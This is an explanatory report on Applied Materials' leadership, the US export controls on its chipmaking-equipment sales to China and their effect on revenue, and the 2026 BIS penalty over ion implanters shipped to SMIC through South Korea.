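# Applied Materials' leadership and US export controls on chipmaking equipment for China

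## Who runs Applied Materials, and why does the US control what it sells to China?

Applied Materials, based in Santa Clara, California, is the largest US maker of the machines that produce computer chips. China is one of its biggest markets and provided 28% of its revenue in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Materials Q3 2026* (2026). (Its fiscal year ends in late October.) Gary Dickerson has been chief executive since September 2013. Since 2020 the US government has narrowed what the company may sell to China. It first restricted sales to particular customers, and since October 2022 it has also restricted them by type of machine and factory. In February 2026 Applied agreed to pay a $252.5 million penalty over shipments to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). SMIC is partly state-owned and is China's leading contract chipmaker,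 which means it makes chips designed by other companies.

### What the company makes

A chip begins as part of a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, on which a factory builds circuits layer by layer. Deposition machines lay down films of metal or insulator. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and etching machines cut away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to change its electrical properties. Between these steps, other machines heat, polish and inspect the wafer. An advanced processor goes through hundreds of steps, with the same few operations repeated many times.

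Applied sells equipment for most of this sequence. Its deposition business covers three methods, according to a company document: physical vapour deposition, in which atoms from a solid source settle on the wafer; chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react and leave a film behind; and atomic layer deposition, which grows the film one layer of atoms at a time. The large gap in its range is lithography, where the Dutch company ASML leads. The other three of the five largest toolmakers are Lam Research and KLA in the US and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

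Because the steps run in a fixed order, a factory that lacks one kind of machine cannot finish a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, recounts in its *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) that SMIC's leaders pressed Applied to deliver its ion implanters sooner because the wait was delaying the expansion of a SMIC subsidiary in Beijing. But a factory can sometimes buy the same type of machine from another company. According to the order, Applied knew that its foreign competitors could quickly supply most of what it sold to SMIC.

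Machines also need spare parts, software and maintenance for as long as they run. Applied's services division brought in $6.4 billion of the company's $28.4 billion revenue in fiscal 2025, while chipmaking systems brought in $20.8 billion, according to its *Proxy Statement* (2026). The company also works closely with its largest customers on future products. In October 2026 it opened a $5 billion research centre in Silicon Valley whose partners include Intel, Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung, as Oreskovic reported in *The AI boom is sending Silicon Valley back to the future* (2026).

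### Dickerson and the people around him

Dickerson has spent most of his career in chip equipment. He started in manufacturing and engineering management at General Motors' Delco Electronics division and at AT&T Technologies, then worked for 18 years at KLA-Tencor (now KLA), where he rose to president and chief operating officer. In 2004 he became chief executive of Varian Semiconductor Equipment Associates, which Applied bought in 2011. He became Applied's president in June 2012 and its chief executive and a director in September 2013, according to his company biography, *Gary Dickerson*. Varian's plant in Gloucester, Massachusetts, still builds Applied's ion implanters, the machines at issue in the SMIC case. Dickerson has also served on the board of the US-China Business Council, which represents US companies that trade with China.

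The biography credits him with increasing revenue more than 3.5 times since 2013. It predates the results for fiscal 2026, when revenue rose another 21% to $34.4 billion, according to *应用材料2026财年第四财季营收104.1亿美元、同比增53%，净利润27.2亿美元* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The multiple is now above four. It is hard to judge how much of that growth is due to Dickerson. Revenue in the last quarter of fiscal 2026 was 53% higher than a year earlier, and Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026) attributes the jump to demand from AI, which has lifted the whole industry.

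Thomas Iannotti, not Dickerson, chairs the board. Iannotti is a retired Hewlett-Packard executive who has been a director since 2005, and Applied Materials (2026) still named him as chairman when it announced a new director in August. He approves the board's agendas and leads the independent directors in their yearly review of the chief executive. Dickerson was the only one of the ten board nominees in 2026 who did not count as independent.

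The board's Audit Committee, chaired by Judy Bruner, former finance chief of the memory maker SanDisk, oversees trade compliance. The committee met 26 times in fiscal 2025, while the full board met four times. Akash Palkhiwala, the finance and operations chief of the chip designer Qualcomm, joined the committee in August 2026. A different committee, chaired by Kevin March, former finance chief of Texas Instruments, oversees the company's public policy activities, including lobbying. The January 2026 proxy statement lists Bruner and March as members of both committees.

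The two managers who matter most here are Brice Hill, the chief financial officer, and Teri Little, the chief legal officer. Hill has held his post since March 2022, after 25 years at Intel and a period as finance chief of the chip designer Xilinx, according to Applied Materials' *Brice Hill*. Applied Materials reports more than 100 investor meetings with Hill in 2025 and more than 20 with Dickerson, the chief executive. Little joined in June 2020 from KLA, where she ran legal affairs, including compliance, according to I-Connect007's *Applied Materials Appoints Teri Little as Senior Vice President* (2020). She signed Applied Materials' *Form 8-K* (2026), the securities filing that disclosed the settlement with BIS. She and Hill also lead the management committee on company-wide risk, and the latest company-wide assessment put geopolitics and trade regulation among the top risks.

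Little public information is available on who heads government affairs. A third-party page, *Applied Materials Inc*, quotes a 2024 company report that mentions a "Managing Director, Government Affairs" but gives no name. Two people have documented roles close to that post. SEMI, the industry's trade association, lists Mario Palacios as senior director of government affairs and head of international trade policy in Washington in an undated speaker biography, *Mario Palacios, Applied Materials*. Its 2023 biography of Dickerson's chief of staff, *Tristan Holtam, Applied Materials*, lists government relations among his responsibilities.

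### When a shipment needs a licence

These people have to work with the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. An exporter must first determine whether the EAR apply to an item, and then whether the shipment needs a licence.

The EAR apply to everything in the United States and to every US-origin item anywhere in the world. Sending a US-origin machine from South Korea to China is a reexport, meaning a shipment of an item under the EAR from one foreign country to another, and it can need a licence just as a direct shipment from Massachusetts would.

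Foreign-made items fall under the EAR only in certain cases. Under the de minimis rule, one such case is when controlled US content makes up more than a set share of the item's value, usually 25%. "Controlled" broadly means that the content would itself need a licence for the same destination. For example, if a machine made in Singapore is worth $4 million and contains $900,000 of controlled US parts, the share is 22.5% and the rule leaves the machine outside the EAR. With $1.1 million of controlled parts, the share is 27.5% and the machine is covered. Labour is not part of the calculation. The rule applies only to items that are actually foreign-made, and BIS found that Applied had wrongly treated items as foreign-made.

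Under the foreign direct product rule, even a chip with no US parts can fall under the EAR if its maker used specified US technology, or machines derived from that technology, and the chip is going to a destination or customer that the rule covers. In 2020 BIS used this rule to cut the Chinese electronics company Huawei off from TSMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker whose factories use US machines. Because chipmakers abroad use equipment like Applied's, the US can restrict sales of some of their chips as well as exports of the equipment itself.

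Most items under the EAR still need no licence for most destinations. Whether an item needs one depends on its technical classification, the country, the recipient and the intended use. SMIC bought 180 machines from Applied for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020, and Applied legally exported most of them without a licence.

BIS can change that for a single customer in two ways, and it used both on SMIC. On 25 September 2020 it sent Applied an is-informed letter, which notifies a particular company that specified shipments now need a licence. BIS cited an unacceptable risk that the equipment would end up in military use. Such a letter binds the company that receives it and takes effect without a change to the published rules. This one covered only certain items, including ion implanters. On 18 December 2020 BIS put SMIC and several subsidiaries on the Entity List, a public list of organisations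 that can receive certain items under the EAR only with a licence. Each listing specifies which items need one, and SMIC's covered every item under the EAR. BIS cited China's policy of fusing military and civilian technology, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and China's military industry.

Even the Entity List restricts only items that are subject to the EAR. An Applied ion implanter of the kind SMIC bought had a core from Massachusetts, but its outer enclosure and the unit that loads the wafers came from Asian factories by way of Singapore. BIS accepts that these two parts were foreign-made and met neither the de minimis test nor the foreign direct product test, so Applied could send them to SMIC without a licence, although the core needed one.

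BIS may approve a licence application, so the requirement is not quite a ban. Applied has filed more than 1,100 applications, including over 100 for SMIC and its subsidiaries between 2020 and 2022. But Applied can lose a sale while waiting for a decision, just as it can if BIS refuses.

### Why control tools as well as chips

The United States also restricts sales of advanced AI processors to China. Those restrictions work only as long as China cannot make the processors itself, which is the main reason the US controls chipmaking machines too. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, argues that having its own complete chip industry would make China's economy and armed forces resistant to future US restrictions on computing. The report calls chipmaking equipment a "crucial chokepoint" and adds that Chinese factories could supply weapons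 and surveillance systems. The committee advocates tighter controls, though it did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

The case for controlling chipmaking equipment is stronger because the equipment lasts. A machine in a factory helps make new chips year after year, whereas a processor does only the work of one processor until it is obsolete. Many of the tools that SMIC bought from Applied before 2020 are still running.

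Huawei's Ascend AI processors illustrate the argument. In 2025 Huawei could still draw on foreign supplies. Many of the processor dies (the silicon pieces that do the computing) in its leading chip reportedly came from TSMC, and the research group Epoch AI describes large stockpiles and smuggling. The 2026 generation, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC, which allows Huawei to keep making AI processors without TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and by its breakdown roughly 70% of them will be from the new generation.

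Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output is still less than 4% of Nvidia's. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip, Huawei produces 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million. The controls partly explain the gap. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor, an even tighter limit in 2026.

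Both shortages involve Applied's machines, but only indirectly. A chipmaker without the best lithography can print fine patterns in several passes, and each extra pass requires more deposition and etching. Memory factories also rely on deposition and etching equipment.

Estimates of how much SMIC can make differ widely. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) puts the whole country's output of relatively advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast 60,000 a month in 2026 for SMIC alone and expected that SMIC would no longer constrain Huawei. The two estimates may measure different things, and installed capacity is not the same as finished chips. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets far fewer working chips from a wafer than TSMC does, and cites a JP Morgan estimate that it takes about eight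 months to turn a blank wafer into packaged Ascend processors. Capacity does look scarce for Chinese designers as a group. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes 15 companies competing for SMIC's most advanced production lines.

China's chipmakers want to reach 100,000 wafers within one or two years, according to the Nikkei report, and they will need many more machines. SMIC and its listed subsidiaries need a licence for any machines that fall under the EAR. Other Chinese buyers face narrower limits, which is why the House Select Committee on the CCP wants countrywide controls.

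## How have the controls changed the company's China business?

Applied has lost some customers and contracts in China because of the controls, but its China business as a whole has not shrunk. Revenue there was $7.3 billion in fiscal 2022, just before the broad controls began to affect it, and $8.5 billion in fiscal 2025. It passed $10 billion in between because Chinese factories bought many machines for making older kinds of chips, which the rules largely did not restrict.

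| Fiscal year | Total revenue ($bn) | China revenue ($bn) | China share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23.06 | 7.54 | 33% |
| 2022 | 25.79 | 7.26 | 28% |
| 2023 | 26.52 | 7.25 | 27% |
| 2024 | 27.18 | 10.12 | 37% |
| 2025 | 28.37 | 8.52 | 30% |
| 2026 | 34.45 | 6.74 (nine months to July) | 28% (nine months to July) |

The revenue totals come from the company, including the $28.37 billion that Applied Materials (2025) reported for fiscal 2025. The China figures are based mainly on the quarterly amounts in opencapital.sh's *China — Revenue*. Applied sometimes quotes a slightly lower share for China because it counts only systems and services. TrendForce (2025) reports that share as 28% for fiscal 2025.

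### October 2022: limits by type of factory

The restrictions of 2020 had singled out customers such as SMIC. On 7 October 2022 BIS began to restrict sales according to what a Chinese factory produced. A supplier now needed a licence to send any item under the EAR to a factory in China that made one of three kinds of advanced chip:

- logic chips, such as processors, on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a finer one (smaller numbers mean newer generations)
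- DRAM, the working memory of computers, with a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated features) of 18 nanometres or less
- flash storage with 128 or more layers of memory cells

BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories. The rule also restricted certain deposition machines directly and barred US citizens and residents from supporting advanced production in China without a licence. The last restriction mattered to Applied Materials because its engineers install and maintain machines inside customers' factories. A year later, BIS added more types of machine to the list.

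Five days after the rule came out, Applied cut its forecast for the quarter then ending. It expected to lose about $400 million in sales that quarter, give or take $150 million, and a similar amount in the next. In November it put the loss for fiscal 2023 at about $2.5 billion, roughly a third of its sales to China the previous year, though it hoped to recover part of this through licences.

The controls soon hurt the company's sales in China. Revenue there fell from $1.80 billion in the quarter to July 2022 to $1.15 billion in the quarter to January 2023, and for the first half of fiscal 2023 it was 38% lower than a year earlier. A slump in the memory market probably caused some of the decline. Sales recovered enough in the second half for the full year's revenue to match 2022.

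The $2.5 billion forecast was an estimate of the sales Applied would lose under the rule, and its lost sales to advanced factories may well have been that large. Purchases by other Chinese customers made up for those losses within the year.

At first, the controls did not reduce Applied's total revenue much. Revenue in the quarter ending in October 2022 was $6.75 billion, slightly above the midpoint of the forecast Applied made before the rule existed. Chipmakers outside China were still waiting for machines, so Applied had other customers to supply.

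### The surge in orders for older chips

Applied could usually equip Chinese factories that made chips on 28-nanometre and older processes without a licence, because they fell outside the thresholds of October 2022. Chinese companies were building many of these factories, whose chips go into cars, household appliances, power supplies and sensors. Applied also shipped a large batch of machines to Chinese DRAM makers whose products stayed on the permitted side of the 18-nanometre line. Chinese customers who feared further controls also had a reason to order early.

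Applied's revenue from China was $8.8 billion in the nine months from August 2023 to April 2024, more than in all of fiscal 2022 or fiscal 2023. China's share of the company's revenue was 43% in the quarter to April 2024. That figure is often quoted as the peak, but Asianet Newsable puts the peak at 45%, in the first quarter of fiscal 2024.

Weak demand elsewhere pushed up China's share of Applied's revenue. From fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2024, China revenue grew by $2.9 billion while revenue from the rest of the world fell by $2.2 billion, so total revenue would have fallen without the growth in China. After the 2022 controls, the company depended on China more than before, although on a different group of buyers.

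The surge in China sales ended in mid-2024. China revenue had fallen to $2.15 billion in the quarter to July, four months before the next major rule, so any assessment of that rule's effect has to account for the earlier decline.

### December 2024: more machines, and the servicing of old ones

On 2 December 2024 BIS added 24 types of chipmaking equipment to its controls and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, including Chinese chip factories and toolmakers. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory.

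For some machines and some customers, BIS removed the de minimis allowance for US content, so a single chip made with US technology could now be enough to bring a foreign-built machine under the EAR. The change matters to Applied because it manufactures in Singapore. BIS exempted machines from Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls, and the exemption adds to Applied's complaint that its foreign rivals face lighter rules.

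Applied at first left its guidance for the current quarter unchanged. In February 2025 it forecast that the new restrictions would cost it about $400 million in fiscal 2025, much of it from machines it could no longer service. A customer added to the Entity List may already own dozens of Applied's machines, and every spare part or software update for them then needs a licence. Unlike a lost machine sale, which is a one-time loss, a lost service contract costs Applied money for as long as the machine would have run.

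China revenue fell to $1.77 billion in the quarter to April 2025, the first full quarter under the new rule. For the full year, it was $1.6 billion lower than in fiscal 2024. The forecast loss would explain only about a quarter of that drop, and the decline had begun well before December. Most of the drop seems to have come from the end of the buying wave. Chinese factories had bought a lot of equipment and needed time to put it to use.

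### Waiting for licences

In August 2025 Reuters reported that turmoil at the agency had stalled thousands of applications from US companies. An official described the backlog as the longest in more than 30 years.

Applied had many export license applications pending when it forecast revenue for the quarter to October 2025, and it assumed that BIS would approve none of them. In the results release, which Earnings Whispers republished, Dickerson warned of lower visibility in the China business. The company was also cautious because it expected Chinese customers to pause buying while they absorbed earlier purchases.

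The cost of such delays is hard to estimate. Applied publishes forecasts of how much business it will lose to each new rule, but a license application that is delayed for months may end in a sale, a refusal or the customer buying elsewhere.

### September 2025: the Affiliates Rule

Until 2025, Entity List restrictions generally applied only to the named company. Applied could sell to a separate, unlisted firm under the ordinary rules, even if a listed chipmaker owned it. The Affiliates Rule, issued by BIS on 29 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations.

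The rule added together the stakes held by listed companies. If one owned 30% of a factory and another owned 25%, their combined 55% brought the factory under the rule, even though neither controlled it alone. Exporters also had to find out who owned their customers. If a supplier knew that a customer had a listed shareholder but did not know the size of its stake, the supplier had to find out or apply for a licence.

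Applied estimated on 2 October that the rule would cost it about $110 million in the quarter then ending and $600 million in fiscal 2026. The $600 million equals about 7% of its China revenue in fiscal 2025 and 2% of its total revenue that year.

Three weeks later the company announced that it would cut about 4% of its workforce, or roughly 1,400 jobs, at a cost of $160 million to $180 million. Apart from the timing, there is little evidence that the controls caused the cuts. Applied cited automation, digital tools and geographic shifts in its business. Those shifts could include China, but the company did not name export controls as the reason. It had also just finished what it called another record year, with fourth-quarter results above the midpoint of its guidance.

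The rule was in force for only six weeks. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and the United States agreed to suspend the rule for a year as part of a wider trade truce. The suspension took effect on 10 November, and Applied restored the $600 million to its outlook three days later.

Even so, the company expected Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment to fall in 2026. TrendForce reported that Dickerson blamed several changes to the trade rules in 2025 for shrinking the part of the Chinese market that Applied could serve. The December 2024 rule remained in place after Applied got the $600 million back.

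The suspension was due to run until 9 November 2026, so the Affiliates Rule is in force again unless BIS extended it. On 12 November, Applied forecast revenue of $11.1 billion, plus or minus $500 million, for the quarter to January 2027, according to 财联社's *美国半导体设备龙头营收、盈利、业绩指引全面超预期* (2026). This latest forecast does not show whether the rule is back in force, because a loss of $600 million a year would be about $150 million a quarter, which is well within that margin.

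Lawmakers have proposed wider limits, including in the MATCH Act, but no new restriction appears to have reduced Applied's total China revenue in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. That revenue was about $2.1 billion in each of the first two quarters and rose in the third.

### Steady sales and a smaller share

China provided 35% of Applied's revenue in the quarter to July 2025 and 28% in the same quarter of 2026. It would be easy to read this as a fall in sales to China, but the amounts are almost identical:

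- 35% of $7.30 billion is $2.56 billion.
- 28% of $9.12 billion is $2.55 billion.

The difference between the two China revenue figures is within the rounding error, since the percentages are rounded and each figure could be off by about $45 million. China's share fell because revenue from everywhere else rose 38%, from about $4.7 billion to $6.6 billion. The US contribution nearly doubled, according to 24/7 Wall St.

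The nine months to July 2026 look much the same. Applied's China revenue rose 3% from the same period of fiscal 2025, while its revenue from other countries rose 15%. Applied had forecast that Chinese spending would fall in 2026, but its own sales there had not fallen by July.

A falling share is therefore poor evidence that a control is working, just as the rising share in 2024 was poor evidence that the controls had failed. The dollar figures are better evidence, but they do not show how much Applied would have sold to China without the rules. The AI boom lifted Applied's sales elsewhere by more than a third in a year, so flat revenue from China, one of the world's largest chipmaking countries, could reflect a large loss. It could also reflect factories that had already bought most of what they needed in 2023 and 2024.

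Memory chips account for part of the growth outside China. DRAM makers provided 30% of the revenue of Applied's chipmaking systems division in fiscal 2026, up from 26% the year before, according to 电子创新网's *AI不只是GPU的生意，应材财报透露的产业变局！* (2026). The article links this increase to high-bandwidth memory for AI processors but cautions that Applied does not report equipment for that memory separately.

Applied Materials (2026) reported revenue of $7.01 billion for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in January, 2% less than a year earlier. Revenue then rose to $7.91 billion, $9.12 billion and $10.41 billion in the next three quarters. The four quarters total $34.45 billion, which matches the annual figure in *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑* (권, 2026). *Applied Materials posts impressive 53% jump in revenue as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) gives $34.31 billion, which does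 not match the quarterly total.

Cailian Press (财联社) reported that net profit for the year rose 44% to $10.1 billion. Dickerson expects the systems division to grow by more than 40% in calendar 2026. That is faster than in the fiscal year because the calendar-year figure includes the strong quarter ending in January 2027 instead of the weak one that opened fiscal 2026.

Applied's sales to China reached $2.55 billion in the quarter to July 2026, the most since the same quarter of 2025 but still 15% below the peak of early 2024. If sales to China were the same in the quarter to October, they made up about a quarter of Applied's revenue that quarter and 27% over the full year.

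## What did the US find about the shipments to SMIC?

Between March 2021 and June 2022, Applied shipped the cores of 54 ion implanters to SMIC without the required licences, and tried to ship two more. The completed shipments were worth about $118 million, less than 1% of the company's China revenue in fiscal 2021 and 2022. Applied had started the machines in Massachusetts and finished them in South Korea, believing that this took them outside US rules. The BIS order of February 2026 explains why that belief was wrong, and Applied admitted the conduct.

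### What Applied stood to lose

SMIC had bought from Applied since its founding in 2000 and was still expanding. Applied expected $52 million of sales to SMIC in the fourth quarter of 2020 from Varian alone, the subsidiary that makes its ion implanters.

Applied estimated that losing SMIC's ion implanter business would cost it $112 million to $150 million a year, and that losing all of SMIC's business would cost more than $1 billion a year. The second figure is surprisingly high, because SMIC spent $1.4 billion on Applied's machines from 2016 to 2020, or about $280 million a year. BIS does not explain the difference. The estimate covered total economic impact, so it may include services and the machines SMIC would need to expand.

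Managers feared that SMIC would turn to foreign suppliers and never come back. In January 2021 a managing director at Varian warned colleagues that several competitors were "knocking on their door" with offers of immediate delivery.

### Half-built in Massachusetts, finished in South Korea

Until September 2020, Applied built the core of each implanter at its plant in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped it directly to SMIC. A core has three or four modules, depending on the model. In spring 2020, Applied's in-house specialists on export rules, the Global Trade Group, began to discuss another route. They expected that the US might soon restrict sales to Chinese customers with military ties, and that SMIC might be one of them.

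Applied called the new process the dual-build. It worked like this:

1. SMIC placed an order, and the Gloucester plant partly built the modules.
2. Gloucester sent them to Applied's subsidiary in South Korea, along with the parts needed to finish them, such as power supplies, controllers and software.
3. Workers in South Korea, some of them from a contractor called Global Engineering, completed and tested the modules.
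4. The subsidiary shipped the finished core to SMIC's factory in China, where it was joined to the enclosure and wafer-loading unit from Singapore.

Applied made its last unlicensed shipment from Gloucester to SMIC on 21 September 2020. The is-informed letter arrived four days later, and the trade group emailed senior executives the same day that Applied could no longer export certain US-origin items to SMIC. The next day, a managing director at Varian told staff to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. So Applied already had the idea for the dual-build, and the letter made it hurry. By March 2021 Applied had expanded both the contractor's site and its own South Korean plant, which until then had mostly refurbished implanters.

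Applied was also applying to BIS for licences to keep shipping from Gloucester. It filed the first application in late 2020 and was still waiting in January 2021, a month after SMIC went on the Entity List. At that point Applied's leaders promised SMIC's leaders that they would get the South Korean shipments moving as soon as possible. Applied considered the two efforts consistent because it believed that machines finished in South Korea, unlike those finished in Gloucester, didn't need a licence.

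The first dual-build machine left South Korea on 23 March 2021, and another 53 had followed by 3 June 2022, including 11 in October 2021. All six SMIC subsidiaries named in the BIS order received at least one. Of the 54 machines, 29 went to the Beijing subsidiary, which had been waiting for implanters for its expansion.

Applied used the dual-build only for SMIC. It kept supplying every other customer from Gloucester and expanded production there, which makes it hard to find an ordinary manufacturing reason for the move to South Korea.

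### Why the machines still needed a licence

The trade group relied on the "substantial transformation" test, which customs authorities use to decide which country a product comes from. Courts ask whether manufacturing has turned the materials into something with a new name, character or use, according to *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials, Rejects Customs' Substantial Transformation Test*, an analysis by the US law firm ArentFox Schiff. Applied's specialists gave most weight to the hours worked in South Korea. The company's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block when a machine met the criteria on a checklist.

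If this step had made the machines South Korean products, the EAR would have covered them only under the de minimis rule or the foreign direct product rule. *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* (2026), by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, points out that SMIC's place on the Entity List did not affect the de minimis calculation at the time. Applied could therefore have sold SMIC a foreign-made machine without a licence if its controlled US content was low enough.

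BIS rejected the argument's first step because the EAR never mention substantial transformation. It held that the machines were still of US origin, and so covered, because Applied had begun building them in Gloucester to fill SMIC's orders. Nearly all the remaining parts, including foreign ones, also came through Gloucester, and Applied sent them to South Korea solely to finish SMIC's machines. Applied's lawyers said a high-voltage power supply, a cable and a few minor parts may sometimes have reached South Korea by other routes, but BIS did not think this was enough to matter.

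The de minimis rule therefore did not apply. In BIS's view, the work in South Korea had only added parts from Gloucester to a half-built American machine, so there was no foreign-made item whose US content BIS could measure, and the hours worked there were irrelevant.

Applied's case was especially weak for the "facilities" module of the high-current implanters, which was not altered in South Korea. It was only stored there until the rest of the machine was ready to go to China.

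Even so, the mistake had some basis. According to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), the EAR define neither "US origin" nor "foreign-made", so companies widely used the customs test. Collmann Griffin, a former BIS official, told the research firm Kharon that this analysis makes sense in other contexts. Griffin objected to using it for export controls because they exist to protect national security, while tariffs exist to protect domestic industry.

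Applied might have failed the customs test too. Fenwick notes that US customs officials generally doubt that assembly alone changes a product's origin if the product had its essential character before assembly. But ArentFox Schiff thinks the machines may well have counted as South Korean for customs purposes, provided Applied was right about how much the work in South Korea changed them. BIS did not rule on whether they did.

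BIS also did not say how much foreign content would have been enough. Wiggin and Dana ask what would happen if a company shipped only loose parts from the US and did all the assembly abroad, or if key foreign parts came directly from their makers. The order settles only cases like Applied's, so manufacturers with other arrangements have to guess how the rules apply to them.

### The penalty

| | Machines | Value |
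|---|---|---|
| Completed reexports | 54 | $118,450,150 |
| Attempted reexports | 2 | $7,800,000 |
| Total | 56 | $126,250,150 |
| Penalty (twice the total) | | $252,500,300 |

The law sets the maximum penalty for each violation at $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The flat amount would have totaled only about $21 million for 56 violations.

Applied also tried and failed to send one machine to SMIC's Beijing subsidiary in November 2020 and another to its Shenzhen subsidiary in July 2022. As Kharon notes, BIS does not say why these shipments failed to go through. BIS estimated their value at $3.9 million each, although none of the completed shipments was worth more than $3.5 million and their average value was $2.2 million.

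Griffin called a maximum penalty rare, and ArentFox Schiff infers that BIS gave Applied no credit for mitigating factors. The $252.5 million penalty was the second-largest BIS had ever imposed. The largest was the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 over shipments to Huawei, according to Supply Chain Dive. Applied's penalty was less than 1% of its annual revenue and roughly what it had expected to earn from two years of ion implanter sales to SMIC.

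Applied must also audit its compliance with the export rules on chipmaking equipment for China. The first audit, covering 2026, is due by 1 July 2027, and the second, covering 2027, is due a year later. The company must also maintain its export training and anonymous hotline.

The most severe term is a suspended three-year ban on taking part in exports from the United States. About 90% of Applied's revenue came from abroad at the time of the shipments, so an active ban would threaten the whole business. BIS can activate the ban if Applied fails to pay on time or to complete and submit the audits. ArentFox Schiff notes that a new export violation would not trigger it, though BIS could still bring a separate case.

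### From the first subpoena to the settlement

The US Attorney's Office in Massachusetts sent Applied its first subpoena in August 2022, a month after the last attempted shipment. Applied disclosed the subpoena that October, saying only that prosecutors wanted information about certain shipments to customers in China.

The wider public learned what the inquiry was about on 16 November 2023, when Reuters' *US chip gear maker Applied Materials under criminal probe for shipments* described the route through South Korea to SMIC, citing three people familiar with the matter. Applied's shares fell 7.3% after the report and the company's quarterly results, released the same day. On that day's earnings call, finance chief Brice Hill said Applied was cooperating fully and remained committed to following the trade rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DOJ Probing Applied Materials' Exports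 to China, Company Says*. Hill declined to say more because the matter was still open.

Applied received more subpoenas from BIS in November 2023 and May 2024, and a second one from the Massachusetts prosecutors in February 2024, according to a company filing quoted by Tom's Hardware. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors, opened its own inquiry in early 2024. Bloomberg's *US Extends Investigation Into Chip-Gear Maker Applied Materials* (2024) reported that Applied said in May 2024 it could not estimate what penalties it might face.

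A further Justice Department subpoena instead sought information on Applied's applications for federal grants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Applied Materials Gets DOJ Subpoena, Adding to Recent Scrutiny* (2024). The company had asked for government support for a planned research centre.

On 11 February 2026 Applied Materials announced the settlement and disclosed that the Justice Department and the SEC had closed their inquiries into the China shipments without taking action. Neither agency has publicly explained its decision. When Freifeld and Ward of Reuters asked that day, the Justice Department did not immediately respond and the SEC declined to comment.

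In 2023, one of Reuters' sources spoke of hundreds of millions of dollars of equipment, but the order covers $126 million. The order's figure may be lower partly because BIS counted only the cores, not the enclosures and wafer-loading units from Singapore. BIS agreed to bring no further case over any of the transactions it had investigated, "including" the 56, so it may have examined shipments that it did not charge. The source may also have been wrong.

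### What the record shows about the executives

According to the BIS order, senior executives at both companies were committed to the dual-build, and Applied's leadership made it a high priority. The order does not name any of them. It does not say whether the board or the legal department reviewed the plan, or who approved the trade group's legal theory.

BIS addressed its charging letter to Gary Dickerson, but it accused only Applied and its South Korean subsidiary. A letter to a company normally goes to a senior executive. Dickerson was chief executive throughout the period, so it is fair to ask what Dickerson knew, but the published documents do not show this. Hill became finance chief in March 2022, after 44 of the 54 shipments had left.

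When BIS (2026) announced the settlement, it said that the compliance staff and the senior trade and production executives responsible for the shipments no longer work for Applied or its subsidiary. Kharon reports that the company dismissed them, but the BIS statement could also describe people who resigned or retired. Dickerson is still chief executive, so BIS evidently did not count him among those responsible.

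### A misunderstanding or an evasion?

In the settlement, Applied admitted to the conduct that BIS described. The company's press release (Applied Materials, 2026) omits this admission and refers to BIS's "allegations" that certain shipments broke the rules because of the company's "misunderstanding" of them. A reader could easily conclude that Applied had settled without admitting anything.

"Misunderstanding" is a fairer word. BIS also uses it and accepts that Applied believed the machines were foreign-made, but it still imposed the maximum penalty.

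Lawyers outside the case disagree about whether BIS treated the shipments as evasion. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) says that BIS cited evidence of active evasion. ArentFox Schiff says that BIS did not accuse Applied of trying to evade the controls. The text of the order supports ArentFox Schiff's reading, because BIS charged the company with unlicensed shipments and attempted shipments but did not allege that it knew they were illegal.

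Wiggin and Dana describe the dual-build as a plan to avoid the licence requirement. That is hard to dispute, because Applied set it up to keep selling to one restricted customer while its licence applications were pending. But a company can try to arrange its production so that the rules do not apply, and believe in good faith that it has succeeded when it has not.

The checklist and the licence applications suggest that Applied's specialists took their own theory seriously. But BIS had warned the company directly about SMIC, and the theory depended on a test that is not in the EAR. Applied was also in regular contact with BIS about licences for the same machines, yet nothing in the order suggests that it asked whether the South Korean route was allowed. This is the hardest fact to reconcile with an innocent mistake, but it falls well short of proving that Applied broke the rules deliberately.

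A criminal case would generally have required proof that someone wilfully broke the rules. Prosecutors may have concluded they could not prove this, but they have not said so.

### Congress and shareholders

There is little sign that members of Congress reacted publicly to the settlement itself. The House Select Committee on the CCP had already criticised the five largest toolmakers in October 2025. It said they had "fueled" China's chip industry and made good money from state-owned and military-linked customers, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Applied Materials, ASML Fueled China Chip-making, Lawmakers Say*. The committee mainly objected to sales that the rules allowed.

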